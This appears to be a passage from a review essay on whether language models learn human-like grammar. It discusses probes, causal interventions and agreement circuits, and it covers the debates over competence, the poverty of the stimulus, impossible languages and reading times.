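These results count against Katzir's claim that the distinction between grammaticality and likelihood is foreign to language models, but they do not establish that a model uses the distinction. Millière explains that a probe finds only a correlation. The probe may have learned the property from its own training examples, or the information may be present in the model but play no part in its output. Li and Kim's simple probe and shuffled labels deal fairly well with the first possibility, but not with the second. Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that the second does occur. When they removed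 some grammatical information from a model's activations, how well a probe could read that information did not reliably indicate how much worse the model's predictions became.

In a Transformer, the last layer's activations at a given token feed only the prediction of the next token. The signal at "is" in "The keys to the cabinet is" therefore can't be what made "is" improbable, because the network computed that probability at the previous token. The signal might instead help predict later tokens. A text with one error probably contains others, so keeping track of errors could improve the network's predictions. Li and Kim mention a similar explanation for why models separate true statements from false ones, but they don't know whether grammatical errors cluster in this way. They also say that nobody yet knows what mechanism puts a sentence on one side of the boundary or the other.

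*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) draws a much bolder conclusion from probes, that models' competence exceeds their performance. It treats a probe's score as a measure of competence and the model's outputs as performance. In models from the Llama and Qwen families, the probes scored 97 per cent on syntax, while the models scored 56.1 per cent when they were asked which of two sentences was better. The paper suggests that the probe could serve as "a reliable ground truth" for competence.

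This comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled sentences from the same benchmark and the models were not. The score also depends on the probe. Li and Kim's cruder probe classified far fewer sentences correctly, and a model's competence can't depend on which classifier a researcher chooses. Activations are part of the mechanism. Like outputs, they are evidence about competence, but inferring competence from either can go wrong.

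### Changing the activations

In an intervention, researchers change part of a model's activity and check whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues did this with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. They already had a probe that read the subject's number from the network's activations. When the network was about to choose the wrong verb form, they shifted the activations slightly to bring the probe's output closer to the correct number, and the network then chose the right form more often. So the network was using the information that the probe had found.

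In 2021 Ravfogel and colleagues similarly altered the activations in BERT that indicate whether a word is inside a relative clause, and BERT's choice of verb form changed in the way English grammar predicts.

Researchers can replace an activation with zero, with its average over many sentences, or with its value from another sentence. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn against using zero. Activations are seldom zero in normal use, so a model may fail because its activity has become abnormal, rather than because it needed the information the activation carried. Using a value from another sentence avoids this problem and allows a more specific prediction, since the model should then behave as if it had read that sentence.

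*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applies this method to a family of constructions that most grammarians analyse together. "I know who the man liked" is complete, although "liked" normally needs an object after it. "Who" is the filler, and the empty place after "liked" is the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it needs a word like "him" at the end. Fillers and gaps also occur in direct questions ("Who did the man like?"), relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked"), clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and several other constructions.

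If a model treats all of these alike, whatever tells it to expect a gap in one construction should work in the others. Boguraev and colleagues took the vector *b* from a sentence without a filler and the vector *s* from a matching sentence with one. They then looked for a single direction *a*, of length 1, such that the model would expect a gap if they replaced *b* with

*b*′ = *b* + (*s* · *a* − *b* · *a*) *a*

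This gives *b* the same value as *s* along the direction *a* and leaves the rest of *b* unchanged. After a successful change, a model given "I know that the man liked" predicts a full stop instead of "him". Because *a* was trained to have this effect, success with the construction used in training is not very surprising, and success with a construction not used in training is better evidence.

In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, a direction taken from some constructions affected the others more than it affected two control tasks, one of which was subject-verb agreement. This is evidence for a shared mechanism, and it agrees with the usual grammatical analysis.

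Other results fit the analysis less well. Even within a single construction, transfer was stronger when the fillers were both people or both things. Standard grammars of English give the difference between people and things no role in the dependency. But in these sentences it changes "who" to "what", so the direction may represent the word as well as the structure. Boguraev and colleagues compare the stronger transfer with people's tendency to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, which increases when some of the words are the same.

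The amount of transfer also varied by construction. Embedded questions, which are common, transferred well to other constructions, and the rare pseudo-cleft ("Who the man liked was the boy") received a lot of transfer. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees common constructions often enough to learn a separate way to process each one, and reuses that processing for rare constructions that resemble them. Relative clauses are the most common of the seven constructions but transferred little to the others, perhaps because they resemble them less.

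Directions from sentences with one clause did not carry over well to sentences with two, such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked". They worked on the first few words, where both kinds of sentence look the same. They lost their effect at the first verb and partly regained it by the last verb. A grammarian would describe the same dependency in both kinds of sentence, but it is longer in those with two clauses.

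Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, covered far more of the grammar, with a coarser method from brain research. Neuroscientists find the brain regions for faces by comparing activity when people look at faces and at other objects. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared activations for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each of BLiMP's 67 sets, and picked out the 1 per cent of units (single numbers in the activation vectors) that differed most.

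Kryvosheieva and colleagues found mostly the same units when they used different sentences from BLiMP. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on BLiMP by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for randomly chosen units. Setting them to their average values also lowered accuracy more than it did for random units, so the result doesn't depend on using zeros. But the drop ranged from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek, and models that lose about eight points still score well above chance. Most of the ability must therefore depend on other units or survive the damage in some other way.

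The overlap between sets is more informative. Two random selections of this size would share about 1 per cent of their units.

| Sets compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two sets on agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this book", "these books") | 68.91% |
| Two sets on agreement between subject and verb | 40.29% |
| Two sets on agreement of words like "herself" | 23.10% |
| Sets on different types of agreement | 15.26% to 23.17% |
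| A set on agreement and a set on something else | 5.72% to 8.23% |

The category "agreement" therefore corresponds to something in these models, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the same pattern in Russian and Chinese. In some of BLiMP's other categories, such as quantifiers and irregular forms, the top units for one set hardly overlapped with those for another. This is expected for irregular forms, because speakers have to learn words like "broken" one at a time and grammars list them separately. No unit in any model was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 sets, so there was no sign of a small group of units that serves all of syntax.

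The method selects units that respond to errors in a sentence. These may differ from the units that produce the correct word. Finding the second kind requires tracing the computation step by step.

### The steps of an agreement circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a task more or less by itself. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the activity everywhere else with averages or with values from another sentence, and check that the behaviour stays the same. They also replace the activity in the circuit itself and check that the behaviour disappears.

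An early example for grammar comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who studied Pythia-70M, a very small model. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Marks and colleagues therefore trained an additional network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. Many of these directions, called features, have a recognisable meaning. In one task the model had to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with a singular verb such as "does". The circuit worked roughly like this:

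1. Features in the early layers register that the main subject, "athlete", is singular.
2. Along one path, this information makes singular verb forms more probable in general.
3. Along another path, features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause help to move the information to the end of the clause.
4. There, features that distinguish verb forms raise the probability of "does" and lower that of "do".

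Marks and colleagues found much the same circuit for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", as one would expect if the model had one way of skipping over whatever comes between subject and verb. This circuit overlapped less with the one they found for simple phrases such as "The parents". The difference is compatible with a grammar that uses a single agreement rule for both, because when the verb comes straight after the subject, the network has nothing to skip and no clause boundary to find.

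The circuit is easy to read partly because it is incomplete. Marks and colleagues kept it small enough to label by hand, and its 86 parts accounted for only 21 per cent of the model's performance on the task.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a much smaller circuit, with 18 neurons and one attention head, in the larger Pythia-1B. Ten of the neurons are active at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head carries the information to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons act. Some of these promote the correct verb form and others, oddly, suppress it.

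Yao and colleagues measured the circuit's contribution with pairs of sentence openings like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They took the log probability of the verb that is correct for the original sentence, subtracted that of the other verb, and averaged this gap over many pairs.

| Change to the model or the sentence | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | +3.48 |
| Replace the circuit's activations with averages | +0.76 |
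| Replace them with those from the other sentence of the pair | −2.29 |
| Use the other sentence itself | −3.48 |

With average values, the circuit no longer carries information about which sentence the model is reading, and the gap shrinks from 3.48 to 0.76, or by 78 per cent. Yao and colleagues call this the circuit's necessity. With values from the other sentence, the model usually favours the wrong verb. The gap moves from 3.48 to −2.29, a change of 5.77, which is 83 per cent of the 6.96 it moves when the subject itself changes. This is the circuit's sufficiency. Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only prepositional phrases, but it had similar effects with relative clauses and in sentences from Wikipedia, and it mostly held up with new nouns and verbs.

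This is the kind of result that Davies's account requires. One small component affects the verb after many different subjects and in several constructions, and a model with a separate store for each noun would have no such component. But the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Another attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. Yao and colleagues also selected the circuit's parts partly by hand, and it failed when they added an adverb to the sentences.

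They also followed the mechanism through training. Pythia-1B chose the correct verb in 99.0 per cent of pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and in 94.8 per cent at the end. The remaining errors involved an intervening noun of the other number, as in the human slip "The keys to the cabinet is". Although accuracy stayed fairly steady, the mechanism kept changing. Two attention heads in layer 15 were mainly responsible at first. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and the neurons gradually shifted to working with it. Ten smaller models, which differed only in the random choices made in training, went through comparable changes. In every model, the three most important heads at the end were a different set from the three at step 2,000.

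### Separate circuits for language and thought?

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of the form of language, from functional competence, which is the ability to use it. Some neuroscientists find such a division in the human brain, though others dispute the evidence. Hanna and colleagues asked whether the division also appears in the circuits of language models. They found a circuit for each of five formal and five functional tasks in five models, then compared the circuits.

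The connections in formal circuits overlapped little with those in functional ones, but formal circuits also overlapped little with each other, so the models had no single language network like the one some neuroscientists find in the brain. However, when Hanna and colleagues tested whether one task's circuit could do another task, circuits did better on tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type.

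These results are compatible because overlap gives every connection the same weight. Suppose that two circuits have 100 connections each and share ten. Those ten make up only about 5 per cent of the 190 distinct connections, but if they account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit could still manage the other's task. Hanna and colleagues conclude only that formal tasks may share some mechanisms. This is modest encouragement for Collins, who takes "competence" to refer to one of several systems that work together in speech. The parts of a model that handle grammar have something in common, but nobody has found a separate system that contains them.

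### A rhyme chosen in advance

Rhyme illustrates the difference between a convention and the process that satisfies it. In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line rhymes with the last word of the first. Poets and readers share this convention, but it doesn't determine when the poet thinks of the word. She might write the second line from left to right and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

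In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyme before writing the line, even though it produces one token at a time. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that led up to "green" and no longer rhymed.

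No one could have predicted these results from the convention alone, or distinguished the two processes with much confidence from the finished couplets alone. The experiment with "green" also separates the part of the process that proposes rhyming words from the part that builds a line towards the proposed word. The second part worked normally even though "green" broke the convention, so the convention seems to affect only the choice of target.

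A study of these features would still be incomplete if it left out the convention of rhyme. "Rabbit" and "habit" have little in common as topics for a line about hunger. We can't explain why the model's features for both words were active together without mentioning that both rhyme with "grab it".

### What a match or a mismatch would establish

Psychologists tried to connect a grammar with a mental process long before anyone could look inside a language model. In Chomsky's grammar of the early 1960s, rules called transformations derived passive and negative sentences from simpler structures. The psychologist George Miller and others proposed that each transformation takes a listener or speaker some time, so sentences with longer derivations should be harder. This became known as the derivational theory of complexity. At first, experiments supported it. People took longer to turn a simple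 sentence into one that was both passive and negative than into one that was only passive or only negative.

Later experiments contradicted the theory. The grammar used an extra rule to derive "The boy was hit" from a longer passive by deleting a phrase such as "by someone", but people did not find the shorter sentence harder. In 1966 Dan Slobin reported that passives were about as easy as active sentences when only one reading made sense. In "The flowers are being watered by the girl", for example, only the girl could be doing the watering. By 1974, when Fodor, Bever and Garrett reviewed the evidence, most psychologists had given up the theory.

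The prediction depended on both the grammar and the assumption that people apply its rules one after another, each taking time, so its failure did not show which was wrong. Fodor, Bever and Garrett gave up that assumption and argued that listeners use quicker strategies to recover the structures the grammar describes. Joan Bresnan instead proposed a different grammar, with fewer transformations, to fit what was known about processing. Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg later pointed out that a listener who carries out several operations at once might need no extra time for a longer derivation. Chomsky denied that a grammar's rules are steps a speaker follows, so he had no reason to expect the times to match.

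A researcher who expects to find one circuit for each rule makes a similar assumption, but about parts of a network instead of seconds. If the circuits don't match the rules, the grammar may not describe the model correctly, or the model may satisfy the grammar in some other way.

Philosophers call the general point multiple realisation. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that creatures with very different brains could have the same kind of mental state, much as one program can run on different machines. The point also holds for procedures. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add as on a clock face, and found that it represents numbers as angles and combines them with sines and cosines. A child who counts round the clock with a finger gets the same answers, so "it adds as on a clock face" is true of both, even though their methods differ.

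Yao and colleagues' results are a case of multiple realisation within a single model. Between step 2,000 and step 18,000, the components Pythia-1B used for agreement changed, while the verbs it chose hardly changed. It is more natural to say that the model knew the agreement rule throughout, or at least behaved as if it did, than that it exchanged one piece of knowledge for another. We would have to say it exchanged them if knowing the rule consisted in having a particular attention head do a particular job. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work by Tigges and colleagues that supports this interpretation, which found that in Pythia models the procedure stays the same across training even when its components change.

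If the model gets the right results, a mismatch between its circuits and the grammar's rules is no evidence against the modest claim. Some mismatches do count against the bolder claim that the model has the grammar's rule as a single component. It doesn't matter if a computation moves from one attention head to another. But if the model had separate components for agreement in questions and in statements, and a researcher could damage either without affecting the other, that would count seriously against the claim that it has one rule for both.

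A patchwork of special cases should also show up in behaviour. Unlike a grammar, a finite list of cases can't cover an unlimited number of sentences, so a model that relied on such a list would fail on combinations it had not learned. Researchers who find a patchwork can use it to predict which sentences the model will get wrong. If the model gets them right, the researchers have probably missed a more general component.

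A match between a circuit and a grammar is weaker evidence for that grammar than it seems, because many grammars predict the same circuit. Almost any grammar of English makes the verb depend on the number of the subject, so a circuit that carries number from subject to verb fits both the toy grammar and the longer version with separate rules for singular and plural. But Yao and colleagues narrowed the attention head's contribution down to a single dimension, which carries the difference between singular and plural, and this favours one rule over two.

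The neurons at the subject are very active for plural nouns, but for singular nouns they are about as active as for words that aren't nouns. The model seems to mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, as some linguists have proposed for English on other grounds. If a researcher silenced these neurons completely, the model would presumably treat plural subjects as singular and still choose the right verb for singular ones. Someone who saw only the errors would conclude, following Evans's test, that the model had lost one of two separate rules, although both numbers depend on the same neurons.

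In the filler-gap experiments, transfer between constructions was well above the controls but far from complete. Boguraev and colleagues ask how systematic a mechanism has to be before it counts as following a rule, which more experiments of this kind won't settle. They note that the mechanism could be an imperfect version of a sharp human rule, or that the categories may be just as fuzzy in people. Researchers can at least set a standard before running the experiment. For two constructions that a grammar treats alike, they could require a direction learned from the first to work almost as well on the second as a direction learned from the second itself, and to have almost no effect on agreement. By that standard, the mechanism in Boguraev and colleagues' models is partly shared across questions, clefts and relative clauses, but it falls short of the single dependency in the grammar.

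## Whether a test on a model bears on human speakers

Suppose that a language model passes every test. It picks the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" and after much longer phrases, it agrees with native speakers about which sentences are grammatical, and researchers find a single component that handles agreement everywhere. A linguist might then make any of three claims:

- The model is a theory of human competence, so what it has learned is what speakers know.
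- The model is evidence about learning, because a learner with no grammar built in has picked up the rule from text.
- The model predicts human performance, such as how long people take to read each word.

A model can be evidence about how language is learned, share the knowledge that speakers have, or predict their behavior, and none of these implies the others. A network might learn agreement from a trillion words by a method that no person uses, which would be evidence about learning but not about what speakers know. A list of word frequencies predicts reading times to some extent, because people slow down at rare words, but the list is not a theory of English.

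### Dupre's argument

The philosopher Gabe Dupre argued in 2021 that language models have little to teach linguists about competence. Millière discusses the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Human competence and human performance differ systematically.
2. Training makes a language model match performance, since the text it learns to predict is a record of what people wrote.
3. Where competence and performance differ, nothing in this training pushes the model towards competence.
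4. So a model's success is weak evidence about competence.

The argument holds only if people's writing differs systematically from their competence. If it differed only by random slips, a model could still learn the rules, because correct sentences would far outnumber any particular slip. Nested clauses are a harder case, because the usual grammar allows them to any depth but writers almost never go beyond two or three levels. A grammar that stopped at three levels would describe nearly all written English just as well. A model that had learned this limited grammar would predict text almost as well as one that had learned the unlimited grammar, so a model's success at prediction couldn't settle which grammar people know.

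Dupre thought looking inside the model wouldn't help, because people might do the same task by different computations. But he allowed that neural networks might provide indirect evidence that a proposed competence would be hard for a child to acquire or for a brain to carry out. He also allowed that a model might acquire human-like rules from performance alone, though he thought this would be surprising.

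Millière replies that the conclusion depends on the first premise, which many linguists reject. Peter Culicover and Ray Jackendoff, for example, have proposed a theory in which the structures people know are much closer to what they say. Millière adds that linguists have defended a wide gap between the two partly by arguing that nobody could learn a grammar from examples alone. If models undermine that claim, they also weaken the case for the premise.

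This reply doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, since a model could still reach human-like behaviour by other means even if the gap is small. But it suggests applying Dupre's argument one rule at a time. Text is a good guide to the rule for agreement, because speakers make fairly few agreement errors and usually recognise them when someone points them out, but it is a poor guide to deep nesting.

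One can also reject the premise by rejecting competence. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. By that definition a model of text is a model of language, but it sets aside the question of what speakers know.

### Do language models refute Chomsky?

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi thought that tests on language models bear on human speakers. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), he wrote that the models' success "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". He also proposed treating the models as theories of human language.

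A difficulty with this second proposal is that a trained network is a very large collection of numbers, not a set of claims. Wilcox and colleagues point out that a network is no more a theory of linguistic cognition than a human brain is. Someone has to say how its behaviour bears on people, and how much a result matters depends on the answer. For example, GPT-2 did badly on sentences like "I know what you burned after reading yesterday". If researchers use GPT-2 as a model of speakers' competence, this failure is a false prediction about English speakers. The failure matters much less if they use GPT-2 as a counterexample to claims about innateness, because it did learn many other patterns.

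In 2024 Danny Fox and Roni Katzir argued that people make mistakes in agreement despite having an error-free competence, while a network has only its error-prone performance. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, answer that linguists can only infer people's competence from their performance, including their judgements about sentences, and could do the same for a network. That seems right, but the competence they inferred would be the network's, and Dupre's doubt about whether people share it would remain.

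Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, defends Chomsky's approach with an argument that goes back to Descartes. Descartes thought that a machine might utter words, even in response to things that acted on it, but could not arrange them to give a fitting reply to whatever someone said. Carchidi's argument runs:

1. In ordinary speech, people say things that their surroundings do not cause, that have no limit in number, and that are nevertheless appropriate.
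2. Such behaviour is neither determined nor random, so it appears to be beyond scientific explanation.
3. Linguists can still explain the system of rules that makes it possible, which is why they separate competence from its use.
4. Language models do not use language in this way, and people who treat them as theories neglect the problem and the reason for the separation.
5. So models explain less about human language than Chomsky's approach does.

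Carchidi acknowledges, however, that Chomsky's approach doesn't explain creative speech either. It explains something narrower, and a model could still be evidence about that. The second premise is also hard to test. The philosopher John Collins, whom Carchidi quotes, writes that a speaker seems to have "harnessed randomness" in a meaningful and appropriate way. A program that samples from a language model does something similar when it draws at random from words that fit the context. Carchidi would deny that the program's output is free in the way speech is, because it depends on a prompt. But no one has a test that distinguishes a remark with no cause from one whose causes are too complicated to trace.

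### A middle position

Chomsky told Millière that language models "can tell us nothing about language, language acquisition, human cognition, anything". Futrell and Mahowald take a position between his and Piantadosi's. Their article appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) is their reply.

Futrell and Mahowald hold that linguistic theory still contains the best description of human competence. To explain how this can be true even if neither brains nor networks contain tidy rules, they use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. Aliens who knew all of physics could predict that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they would miss the simple explanation that a person wants coffee. "Wants coffee" is a real pattern because it makes prediction easy, whatever happens among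 the atoms. Futrell and Mahowald think that "grammatical subject" is also a real pattern, both in people and in networks.

More controversially, Futrell and Mahowald expect brains and networks to have similar mechanisms. In vision research, networks that engineers had trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors and other features like those in the visual systems of primates. Futrell and Mahowald explain this with a principle from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so different systems tend to find the same ones. They think language is also such a problem.

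In his commentary, Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading every text ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark. This is true, but they would mainly learn which methods of catching prey are possible. Pythia-1B switched to different attention heads during training, which also suggests that models and people are more likely to share a general procedure than the parts that carry it out.

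Other commentators deny that models are relevant at all. Bolhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call them useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and analyse strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system can use probabilities and also build hierarchical structures. Adding probabilities to the toy grammar shows how. Suppose a noun phrase consists of "the" and a noun with probability 0.8, and of a smaller noun phrase plus a prepositional phrase with probability 0.2. If the grammar's other choices also have probabilities, it gives every sentence a probability, but it still puts phrases inside phrases and makes the verb agree with the head. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network does anything like this.

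Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls it self-serving to judge models by how well they fit one theory of language. Lidz and Howitt reply in *LLMs are not children* that formal theory explains more than the models do about what human languages are like and how children acquire them. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models and children learn along different paths. Tom McCoy suggests that networks may succeed because they have learned the structures that Chomsky's followers describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this would be a striking victory for those linguists, so a model's success doesn't by itself favour one theory of competence over another.

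### How much text a learner needs

The main argument for innate grammatical knowledge is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children know more about their language than they could have learned from what they hear. People have meant at least three things by it:

- No learner without innate grammar could get the rules from examples, however many it had.
- A learner could get them from enough examples, but children don't hear enough.
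- Children don't hear the particular sentences that would distinguish the right rule from a simpler wrong one.

Linguists have often supported the claim about all learners with a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. A learner hears only correct sentences, from either a language that allows nesting to any depth or one of many languages that each stop at some fixed depth. If she never settles on unlimited nesting, she fails when her language allows it. If she does settle on it, she has heard only finitely many sentences by then, and all of them also belong to some language with a limit. If that language is the one she is hearing, no later sentence will reveal her mistake. So no learner can be certain to succeed with all these languages.

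But Gold required success in every case, which real learners don't need. A learner who tracks probabilities can treat the prolonged absence of deeper sentences as evidence that the language excludes them. Models that write fluent English weaken the claim further, because nobody gave them a grammar, but they do not refute the claim about quantity. GPT-2 learned from about 8 billion tokens, which Wilcox and colleagues compare to eight human lifetimes of language, assuming that a child hears about 11 million words a year. At that rate a five-year-old has heard 55 million words, though the true figure varies enormously between children.

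In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on 100 million words or fewer, including children's books and speech to children. According to Millière, the best model in the 100-million-word track came within about 3 per cent of human performance on BLiMP. In a 2023 study, Wilcox and others found that 90 million words were enough for networks to learn how fillers like "who" relate to gaps, along with most of the restrictions on where a gap can occur.

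Results from smaller samples are less favourable. Wang and colleagues trained networks on speech that one child heard in the first two years of life. The networks learned to tell nouns from verbs but struggled with subject-verb agreement. Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words of speech to children and tested them on yes/no questions. To turn "The keys that are on the table are old" into a question, English speakers move the main verb to the front, which gives "Are the keys that are on the table old?" Moving the first "are" instead would give the ungrammatical "Are the keys that on the table are old?" The networks did not learn the correct rule and tended to rely on word order or on particular words.

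That result is the best evidence here for a stronger innate bias, but other training methods give different results. Mueller and Linzen first trained Transformers to predict text and then taught them to form questions. Models first trained on five million words of simple language, such as speech to children, showed a stronger preference for structural rules than models first trained on up to a billion words of Wikipedia or web text. In a 2023 study, McCoy and Griffiths gave a network the preferences of another kind of learner before training it on speech to children. The network then learned syntax better than ordinary networks.

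Futrell and Mahowald stress that every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Older theories of learning assumed that this bias had to come from restricting the learner's options, for example if children could consider only certain grammars. Large networks can represent almost anything, including a memorised copy of their training text, but they tend to settle on simple generalisations. Their success therefore counts against the claim that a learner needs strict limits specific to language, but not against innate bias in general.

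### Removing the sentences that matter

Researchers can test the claim about missing sentences by removing such sentences from the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They trained models on a corpus of 100 million words from which they had deleted every such phrase, and the models still generalised to new examples. The models probably drew on related constructions that are more common, and Misra and Mahowald tested this explanation by deleting some of those as well. Models that did see the construction in training generalised better when the examples were more varied.

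Patil and colleagues (2024) filtered a wide range of constructions out of the training text and tested the models on BLiMP. In most cases the filtering had a fairly small effect. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial English-like text in which the subject was always next to its verb. It contained sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets", but none like "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The text was therefore consistent with verbs agreeing with the subject and with verbs agreeing with the nearest noun. The networks tended to make the verb agree with the subject.

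These experiments undermine the inference from "children never hear such sentences" to "children must know the rule innately", because other sentences can supply indirect evidence. But the conclusion applies to children only if the models also learn from a realistic amount of text. Ahuja's text was artificial, and 100 million words is more than most estimates of what a five-year-old has heard. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) therefore proposes training models on 10 to 50 million words and withholding the direct evidence.

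### Languages that nobody speaks

Linguists also use innate grammar to explain what languages have in common. If children can consider only certain kinds of grammar, languages with other kinds could never become established. Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn such "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, and so differ fundamentally from people. In 2020 Mitchell and Bowers had indeed found that an older type of network could learn agreement in text with reversed word order or even randomly shuffled words.

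Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald and Potts (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled each sentence's words at random, some by a fixed rule, and some only over short distances. Another put an agreement marker four tokens away from the verb. The models learned English best, as measured by perplexity (2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token in bits, so lower is better). Among the shuffled versions, short-range shuffling raised perplexity the least and random shuffling the most.

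Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the difficult languages are merely more complex or more random. A simple calculation supports this objection for random shuffling. If a sentence has ten different words and English allows them in only one order, shuffling makes all 10! = 3,628,800 orders equally likely. This adds log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits of surprisal, or about 2.2 bits per word, so even a perfect model would have a perplexity about 4.5 times as high as on the unshuffled sentences.

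This doesn't explain the results for fixed shuffles. If a rule *f* turns every sentence *s* into a different string *f*(*s*), and no two sentences into the same one, a perfect model of the altered language would set

P′(*f*(*s*)) = P(*s*)

and would have the same perplexity as a perfect model of English. A higher perplexity must therefore come from the learner. It may still reflect a general preference rather than a linguistic one. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that the models favour languages in which words that predict each other are close together, as they usually are in human languages, and that this preference is useful for much besides language.

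Another problem, which Tim Hunter raised in 2025, is that the study didn't compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. Counting four tokens from the verb may be harder than putting the marker right beside it, but Chomsky's claim is about the difference between rules that count words and rules that refer to phrases. A fairer test would compare the counting rule with one that puts the marker after the whole phrase that follows the verb.

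Studies of more languages have weakened the original result. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that, across several language families, models' learning did not separate attested languages from impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) used the same method as Kallini and colleagues and found no stable boundary, with GPT-2 often preferring the impossible version. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar. Kallini and Potts, in their commentary *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), favour asking which impossible languages are hard for models, and why, over a simple pass or fail.

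The evidence about people is also mixed. In 2003 Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real Italian and a version with impossible rules. The speakers learned both about equally fast and well. Brain recordings suggest that people process impossible rules differently, with less activity in the language areas. In a 1993 study by Smith and colleagues, a man with an exceptional gift for languages seemed to learn an impossible word order but not a rule that required counting words.

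Bowers and Mitchell conclude that a model that learns even some impossible languages can't be an adequate model of human learning. That is a fair objection to treating the model as a complete theory of how a child learns language. But if a network can learn both English and a counting language, then a learner doesn't have to be incapable of learning counting languages in order to learn English. The absence of counting languages among human languages would still need explaining, and an innate restriction in people is still one possible explanation.

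### Reading times

Psychologists often assume that the time people spend on a word rises in a straight line with its surprisal:

reading time = *a* + *b* × surprisal

They estimate the constants *a* and *b* from data. In the earlier invented example, "is" had about 2.6 bits more surprisal than "are". If each bit adds 4 milliseconds, people should spend about 10 milliseconds longer on "is".

Models that predict text better also predict reading times better up to a point, after which the relationship reverses. Shain and colleagues (2022) found that the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times in several datasets significantly better than larger models such as GPT-3, although the larger models were better at predicting the next word. Oh and Schuler (2023) reported a similar pattern. This is likely because large models are trained on and retain far more text than any reader, so they can predict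 names and rare phrases that make people pause.

Futrell and Mahowald cite research up to 2025 that fits this explanation and suggests that people predict upcoming words with tighter limits on memory and other resources than Transformers have. Other studies have found effects that surprisal alone doesn't seem to explain, including how much people slow down when a sentence turns out to have an unexpected structure, as in "The old man the walls". Nair and Phillips argue in their commentary that predicting difficulty is different from describing the mental steps that cause it.

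This is roughly what one would expect from Chomsky's distinction. If human performance combines knowledge with a limited memory, a model with fewer limits could know the grammar better and still be worse at predicting what readers do. Large models also make hardly any grammatical mistakes, as Millière notes, whereas people make them regularly. The model with the best grammar scores is therefore not necessarily the best model of human performance.

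### Which accounts of competence are at risk

Some accounts of competence claim that people know a certain pattern but couldn't have learned it from the language around them. A language model can count against such an account. Philosophers of science use the term "modal model" for a model that helps to establish what is possible, and *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies the term to language models. If a network with no built-in grammar learns the pattern from text, then the pattern can be learned from text. If the network also needs no more language than a child hears, and learns the pattern without seeing sentences that directly demonstrate it, there is much less reason to think that children must know it innately.

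Even if a network learns a structural rule from its training data, children could be born with a preference for such rules and never need the evidence that the network used. A network's failure is even weaker evidence about children than its success, because children can see what people are talking about and get responses when they speak, while most models have only text.

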